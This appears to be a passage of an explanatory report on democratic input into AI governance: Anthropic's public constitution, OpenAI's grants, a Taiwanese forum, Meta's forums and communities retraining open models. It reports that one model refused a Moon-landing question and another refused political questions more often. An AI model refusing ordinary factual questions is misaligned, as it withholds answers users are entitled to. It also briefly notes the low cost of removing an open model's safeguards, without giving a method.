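Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its standard one, keeping everything else the same. As with the Apertus charter, an AI system judged which answers best followed the principles, and each model learned to favour those answers.

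### How the public's model compared

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a general knowledge test and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

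The models differed more on contentious questions. When researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political opinions, though, the public's model seemed to refuse more often. Huang and colleagues think both behaviors come from that model's emphasis on objectivity.

These results show that about 1,000 people without technical training can write rules that a developer can use without making the model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model obeyed the rules, because Huang and colleagues could not measure that directly. Participants also did not decide what should happen when two rules conflict, so these conflicts were resolved during training, even though participants might have argued about them most.

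Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project decided what to ask, which statements to remove and how much agreement a statement needed to be included. They published the data and code so that others could check these choices. Nothing obliged Anthropic to use the result, and it kept its own constitution for its commercial models, though in March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

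### OpenAI's grants and a forum in Taiwan

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said at the start that the results of the programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, would not be binding. It later formed a team to continue the work. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and revised some passages.

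A separate OpenAI pilot in June 2023 was more directly related to release decisions. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which AI risks worried them most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the ranked list was meant to inform "model evaluations and release criteria". For example, if the public fears fraud more than biological weapons, it might want developers to run different tests before a launch. But OpenAI would still write the criteria, apply them and decide whether to offer a model through an API or publish its weights.

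Governments can also run such forums. A transcript on SayIt, a public archive, records a Taiwanese event in which more than 450 people, including 120 practitioners, deliberated in groups of ten using software from Stanford. Their conclusions went to policymakers. Neither a ministry nor a company has to follow a forum's advice, but a ministry can propose a law that applies to every company, and voters can punish the government for ignoring the advice.

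### Legitimacy, knowledge and cost

Supporters of these exercises argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, people should be able to discuss a policy and understand the reasons for it. Like Seger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also appeal to the fairness of the process.

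Recruiting participants also helps prevent the most vocal groups from dominating a forum. A trade association can send a long submission to a consultation, but it cannot fill a recruited forum with its own members. This protection is incomplete when nine in ten of the people interviewed do not attend. It is still much better than an open call for comments, and organisers can improve it by making attendance easier, as Meta does by providing internet access and childcare to participants who need them.

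Many participants still know little about AI when a forum ends. In the forum on AI glasses, the share of Americans who could correctly say what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. They did better on definitions, with the share who could describe "frontier AI" rising from 51% to 79%. But the questions they discussed did not require much technical knowledge. Someone can decide whether glasses should record strangers without knowing how a model learns.

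A forum on releasing weights would be more demanding. Participants would need to understand that nobody can recall a published model, and to compare its dangers with those of models people already have. They would also hear experts disagree, as NTIA did. Legislators have to make the same judgement, often with less time to study the question than a forum could offer. A more serious worry is that whoever writes the briefing could steer the outcome, since participants know little to check it against, though having people on opposing sides write it together would help.

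Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. If every group in the 2023 forum had eight to ten members, as Meta describes, there were about 155 to 193 groups. Each would once have needed a trained moderator. Software now does that job, though a fifth of the Americans in the forum on glasses thought it sometimes tried to influence their group. Polis is cheaper still because nobody has to meet, but its users vote without hearing from experts or one another. Either method would cost a company little compared with training a large model.

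### Publicity without power

A company gains good publicity from a forum whether or not it acts on the results. Meta can choose a subject on which it expects a comfortable answer, then describe its own plans as a response. None of the four forums on AI bound Meta to do anything. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that product teams "receive briefings" to help inform their work.

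In Meta's defence, Stanford publishes the full results, including the unwelcome ones. Anyone can point out that a majority of Americans in the 2023 forum opposed chatbots using their past conversations without their knowledge, and object if Meta does it. Broxmeyer argues that the forums set out principles for the long term, so their effects may take years to appear. But any pressure on Meta to follow the results would have to come from newspapers, regulators or customers, because the participants have no further role once the forum ends.

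Meta could give a forum more power. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, an outside body, and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. It could also promise to follow a forum's decision on a narrow question, such as whether to publish the weights of a particular model. Shareholders might object, and a forum in four countries could hardly represent everyone a release would affect. More modestly, Meta could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation. That would take little effort and would show outsiders which recommendations the company was unwilling to accept.

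### A community's own rules for an open model

The Americans who wrote the public constitution needed Anthropic to train a model on its 95 ideas, and the company could have declined. With open weights, a town, a union or a religious community could hold its own vote and train a copy of the model to follow the result, even if the original developer disagreed. Huang and colleagues published enough of their method for others to adapt it.

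Retraining of this kind does not require the developer's consent. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions that the original evaded, and published the new version as R1 1776. If removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, as the House committee chairmen estimated for Z.AI's model, a well-organised community could probably afford to add some rules of its own.

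But Perplexity decided by itself what R1 should say. It is hard to find a clear case of a community that deliberated, wrote rules and then applied them to an open model. The Apertus charter came fairly close, but the Swiss residents surveyed did not write it, and the team already controlled the model. Some developers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, want large numbers of people to govern AI systems by voting online. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) found that mainstream AI developers had not yet seriously adopted decentralised governance.

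Organisation is likely to be more of an obstacle than technology. A community needs members who agree to be bound by the result, someone to run the vote, and money to host the model and repeat the training when a better model appears. BigScience's volunteers had much of this for a year, until the project ended. A school board or a church already has members and meetings, so it might manage more easily than a group that forms around a model.

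If such a community succeeded, its members would govern their own copy more democratically than Meta's participants govern Meta's products. But if a town voted that its AI glasses must never record strangers, and installed an open model that followed this rule, visitors wearing Meta's glasses could still record everyone in the town square. The residents would need a law to stop them.
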